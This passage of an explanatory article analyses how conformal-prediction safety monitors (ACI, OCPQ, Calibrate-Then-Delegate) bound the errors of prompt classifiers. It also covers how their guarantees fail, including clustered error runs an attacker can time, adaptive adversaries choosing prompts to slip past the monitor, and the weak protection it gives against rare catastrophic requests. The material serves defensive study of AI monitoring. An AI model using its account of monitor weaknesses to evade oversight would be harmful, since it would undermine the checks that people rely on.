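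The proof needs no probability. If the working rate falls below 0, the limit goes to the top of the scale and cannot fail, so the rate rises again. If it goes above 1, the prediction set is empty and always fails, so the rate falls. It therefore stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up all the changes over $T$ outputs gives

$$\text{number of errors}-\alpha T=\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma}.$$

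With the numbers in the table, the right side is between −191 and 11, so the first 10,000 outputs will include at most 511 errors, even if an attacker knows the working rate and picks every prompt to cause an error.

Gibbs and Candès predicted the volatility of share prices with a coverage target of 90 per cent. With a fixed error rate, coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae fell far below the target during the 2008 financial crisis. The coverage of adaptive conformal inference (ACI) over two-year windows varied no more than independent coin flips with a 90 per cent chance of success would. ACI still depended on the choice of score, and its coverage swung widely when they stopped dividing each forecast error by the forecast.

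### What the average can hide

Errors can come in clusters. Suppose 3,800 harmless outputs in a row stay within their limits. The working rate climbs from 5 to 100 per cent, and the limit drops to the bottom of the scale. Someone who then starts sending harmful prompts can cause 211 errors in a row before the limit returns to the top. Those errors make up 5.3 per cent of all the outputs, which is within the guarantee. A developer can cap the working rate at 5 per cent. This shortens the longest possible run of errors to 11 and keeps the upper bound on the error rate, but the limits will then often be higher than necessary.

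Wide sets can also make up for narrow ones in the long-run coverage rate. *Adaptive Conformal Inference by Betting* (2024) gives the example of a trivial predictor that meets the long-run target by usually returning the whole range and otherwise an empty set. Principato and Stoltz (2025) point out in *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* that ACI and its extensions generally don't guarantee anything about the size of their sets. One remedy is to require the right coverage separately among all rounds that used the same limit. Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025) study this requirement in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* and also extend ACI to overlapping groups of inputs.

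ACI can make the limits less accurate even when the traffic never changes. A perfectly calibrated limit would fail about 500 times in 10,000 outputs, give or take 22. ACI allows an excess of only 11, so it sometimes has to move away from the right limit to keep the number of failures within that bound. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that if the permitted deviation in the error share shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt T$, an algorithm can satisfy it on every sequence and still do about as well as split conformal prediction on unchanging traffic. A tighter constraint makes the limits less accurate on such traffic, whatever the algorithm.

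### Learning from a few checked inputs

ACI requires feedback after every output on whether the limit held. For a monitor that screens user prompts, somebody would have to label every prompt. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) reduces this requirement with a method that receives the correct label only when the prediction set contains it, but somebody still has to check every set.

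In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) study a system that never receives feedback on whether the prediction sets it released were right. In each round, the system receives a prompt and either outputs a prediction set or asks a person or a stronger model for the label. Each round in which it asks counts as a miss.

The algorithm OCPQ (online conformal prediction with queries) starts from a classifier that gives each label a probability. It outputs the set of labels whose probabilities are within $m$ of the highest one, so $m=0$ gives only the top label and $m=1$ gives them all. OCPQ chooses $m$ from a finite list $M$ using a reward. The reward is 0 if the set lacks the correct label and $1-m(1-\beta)$ if the set contains it, where the user picks $\beta$ between 0 and 1. With $\beta=0.75$, the reward for a set containing the correct label is 1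 at $m=0$, 0.9 at $m=0.4$ and 0.75 at $m=1$.

1. Give every threshold on the list a running total of zero.
2. In each round, ask for the label with probability $\varepsilon$. If the label arrives, work out the reward $R$ that each threshold would have earned, and add $1-(1-R)/\varepsilon$ to its total.
3. In all other rounds, draw a threshold with probability proportional to $e^{\eta\times\text{total}}$, output its set, and add 1 to every total.

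Adding 1 to every total leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the system learns only from labels. On average a total grows by

$$(1-\varepsilon)\times1+\varepsilon\Big(1-\frac{1-R}{\varepsilon}\Big)=R$$

per round. A few labels at random moments therefore give an unbiased estimate of what every threshold would have earned over the whole stream, including thresholds that the system never used.

*Regret* is the reward that the best single threshold would have earned, minus what the algorithm earned. Skalse and colleagues prove that OCPQ's expected regret over $T$ rounds is at most

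$$\frac{\ln|M|}{\eta}+\varepsilon T+\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}T.$$

The first term comes from starting without knowing which threshold is best, the second from the rounds used for asking, and the third from noisy estimates. Setting $\varepsilon=T^{-1/3}$ and $\eta=T^{-2/3}\sqrt{\ln|M|}$ balances the terms.

Coverage follows in a few lines. The threshold $m=1$ always includes the correct label and earns $\beta$ every round, so the best threshold earns at least $\beta T$. OCPQ earns at least $\beta T$ minus its regret. Only covered rounds earn anything, and none earns more than 1, so there must be at least that many of them. Hence

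$$E[\text{coverage}]\ \ge\ \beta-\frac{2\sqrt{\ln|M|}+1}{T^{1/3}}.$$

The choice of reward matters because low regret on the standard loss for estimating quantiles does not ensure any useful coverage when an adversary picks the data, as Ramalingam and colleagues show.

### The bound in numbers

With 6,404 prompts and 32 thresholds, OCPQ queries a label in 5.4 per cent of rounds, or about 345 times, because the cube root of 6,404 is about 18.6. The guaranteed coverage is below $\beta$ by $(2\sqrt{\ln 32}+1)/18.6$, or about 25 percentage points, so with $\beta=0.9$ it is about 65 per cent.

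| Rounds | Share queried | Labels needed | Loss of guaranteed coverage | The same loss in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,404 | 5.4% | 345 | 25.4 points | 1,629 |
| 100,000 | 2.2% | 2,154 | 10.2 points | 10,176 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0% | 10,000 | 4.7 points | 47,232 |

These figures are for expected coverage, averaged over the algorithm's random choices. Skalse and colleagues also bound the coverage of a single run, but for 6,404 prompts and 95 per cent confidence, that bound is 77 percentage points below $\beta$, which makes it almost useless.

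A better algorithm would not help much, because Skalse and colleagues show that no method in this setting can have worst-case regret that grows more slowly than $T^{2/3}$. In the worst case, querying the prompts that look most informative is also no better than querying at random.

### The safety-monitoring experiment

Skalse and colleagues tested OCPQ on WildGuardMix, a collection of plain prompts and adversarial rewrites that disguise harmful requests. The dataset has 14 labels, one for safe prompts and 13 for kinds of risk. They trained a small classifier, DistilBERT, on plain prompts only. On a separate test set, its accuracy was 78.5 per cent for plain prompts and 59.1 per cent for adversarial ones.

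They then ran OCPQ ten times on 8,584 plain prompts and ten times on 6,404 adversarial ones. At any given coverage, the adversarial prompts required larger sets. With $\beta=0.75$ on the adversarial stream, the results depended on the number of thresholds in the list.

| Thresholds | Coverage | Guaranteed coverage | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 77.6% | 54.1% | 5.75 |
| 64 | 72.1% | 47.6% | 2.99 |

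Queried rounds count as misses in the coverage figure, so with 64 thresholds about 76 per cent of the sets that OCPQ released contained the correct label. A set of three labels may include both "safe" and a kind of risk, and the developer then still has to decide whether to block the prompt.

Actual coverage was far above the guarantee, so the sets were larger than necessary. An adaptive version estimates its coverage from the queries and adjusts $\beta$ as it goes. In tests on images, this brought coverage closer to the target and made the sets smaller.

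ACI, which received every label, produced smaller prediction sets than OCPQ at the same coverage. Skalse and colleagues found the gap surprisingly small, given that OCPQ received only about 5 per cent of the labels.

Both comparisons were made under easy conditions, however, because the researchers shuffled each stream, which made the prompts within it exchangeable. A developer who knew this could label the first 345 adversarial prompts, run split conformal prediction on the rest, and have a guarantee of 90 per cent coverage for each remaining prompt. That is 85 per cent overall if the labelled prompts count as misses, compared with 65 per cent for OCPQ with $\beta=0.9$ and 32 thresholds. OCPQ gives up those 20 points so that its guarantee holds in any order. In a separate test with images, the stream changed abruptly from clean photographs to corrupted ones, and OCPQ recovered quickly.

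### Inputs that react to the system

OCPQ's theorem assumes an *oblivious adversary*, who fixes the whole sequence of prompts before the first round. This adversary may know the classifier, the algorithm and $\beta$, and may choose prompts as hard as they like. The theorem does not cover an *adaptive adversary*, such as a person who sees that a prompt got through and sends more like it.

| Method | What the developer must learn | Adversary |
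|---|---|---|
| ACI | whether every limit held | adaptive |
| Yang and colleagues | whether every set was right, and the label if it was | adaptive |
| OCPQ | the label in a few random rounds | oblivious |

Regret is hard to interpret when people react to the system, because it compares the system with a fixed threshold on the same prompts, although a different threshold would have brought different prompts. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) defines *policy regret*, which counts what would have happened under the other choice. It proves that an algorithm that sees only the results of its own choices cannot keep policy regret low against every adaptive adversary. Suppose a user turns hostile for good if the system blocks their first, harmless request. Allowing that request would have avoided every later attack, but the system had no way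 of knowing that. If people react only to the last few rounds, an algorithm can do well by keeping each choice for a batch of rounds longer than their memory, but attackers who save the prompts that worked can react to much older rounds.

Coverage is probably less fragile than set size, because the step from regret to coverage uses only the fact that a full set is right for any prompt. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) note in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that the proof for a similar algorithm, which also learns from random queries, extends easily to adaptive adversaries. OCPQ's coverage bound may well extend in the same way if nobody can predict which prompts the system will query, but Skalse and colleagues leave the question open.

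### Passing cases to a stronger monitor

*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) checks inputs where a check is likely to change the answer, rather than choosing them at random as OCPQ does. A probe on the model's activations, which takes little compute, scores every message as high-stakes or not. A larger language model, the expert, takes more compute and rescores only some of the messages.

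Pona and colleagues train a second probe to predict the *delegation value* of each message, which is the probability that the expert gives to the correct label minus the probability that the first probe gives to it. The system calls the expert when the predicted value is above a threshold. They use this value rather than the first probe's uncertainty because the expert may do no better than the first probe on the messages where that probe is uncertain, and the first probe may be confidently wrong on others. In one case, a user asked how to damage someone's car and the first probe confidently rated the exchange low-stakes.

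To set the threshold, the developer chooses a limit on either the share of expert calls or the error rate. The developer then runs a statistical test on candidate thresholds in an order fixed beforehand, stopping at the first one that fails. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every threshold that passed meets the limit.

Pona and colleagues asked for at least 80 per cent accuracy with $\delta=10$ per cent and repeated the procedure on 500 random splits of the data. The comparison method skipped the test and accepted any threshold whose observed error was at most 20 per cent.

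| | With the test | Without the test |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the accuracy target | 5.6% of splits | 43.6% |
| Found a usable threshold | 66.0% of splits | 99.2% |
| Messages sent to the expert | 45.2% | 20.8% |
| Average accuracy | 82.3% | 80.3% |

The method returned nothing in a third of the splits because no threshold passed the test. With about 555 messages in the test, a threshold passes only if it results in roughly 98 mistakes or fewer, an observed error rate below 18 per cent.

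The method also works with a poor expert. When the expert was a small model that did worse than the probe on average, the system sent it only about 35 per cent of messages, even though the budget allowed 80 per cent.

These guarantees require messages drawn independently from one source, so they fail when somebody starts choosing messages to get past the monitor. The accuracy target also treats all mistakes alike. Half of the messages in these datasets are high-stakes, so a system with 80 per cent accuracy could miss 40 per cent of the high-stakes ones. After release, a developer can't use the expert's answers alone to track the overall error rate, because the system doesn't choose those messages at random. The developer also needs the expert to check some randomly chosen messages.

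### When a single failure is a catastrophe

As the number of rounds grows from 6,404 to a million, OCPQ's loss of guaranteed coverage shrinks from 25 percentage points to 5, but the same loss counted in rounds rises from about 1,600 to 47,000. This larger count is acceptable for harms that add up slowly, such as rude answers or needless refusals, because they are spread across a million users. Only the count matters if one missed prompt can do irreparable damage.

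If six of 6,404 prompts come from someone who wants to build a weapon, the monitor can miss all six and lose less than 0.1 percentage points of coverage. Treating such prompts as a separate group helps only if the developer can recognize them. Even then, ACI with the settings above could allow 11 errors in that group before its limit reached the top of the scale.

Setting the target to zero doesn't solve this, because ACI then becomes more cautious only after an error, and here even one error is too many. Its working rate falls by 0.5 points after each error and never rises, so a system starting from 5 per cent can make 11 errors before it becomes fully cautious for good.

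Plaut and colleagues study a system that, in each round, either acts alone or first asks a mentor, who shows the right action. The aim is to bring the total probability of catastrophe over all rounds close to the mentor's. They assume that copying the mentor's action from a similar input is nearly as safe as asking again. Even so, if the share of rounds in which a system asks shrinks toward zero, the system is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, although the mentor never would. The proof divides the inputs into many small regions, each with its own right action. The system never asks about most regions, so it has to guess, and the small risks from its wrong guesses add up.

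The result becomes positive if the mentor's behaviour also follows a sufficiently simple rule from a known class. The system then learns the rule from random queries, and asks for help whenever the current input is too far from every input on which the mentor took the proposed action. Both the added risk of catastrophe and the share of rounds in which the system queries the mentor go to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also get useful work done in a world they cannot reset.

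For language models, the assumption about similar inputs is again the smoothness assumption, which no finite set of tests can confirm. The bound on the share of rounds with a question also falls discouragingly slowly. If $n$ numbers describe an input, the bound falls roughly as $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$ over $T$ rounds. With ten numbers, and ignoring constants and logarithms, it takes about 4 trillion rounds to reach one half.
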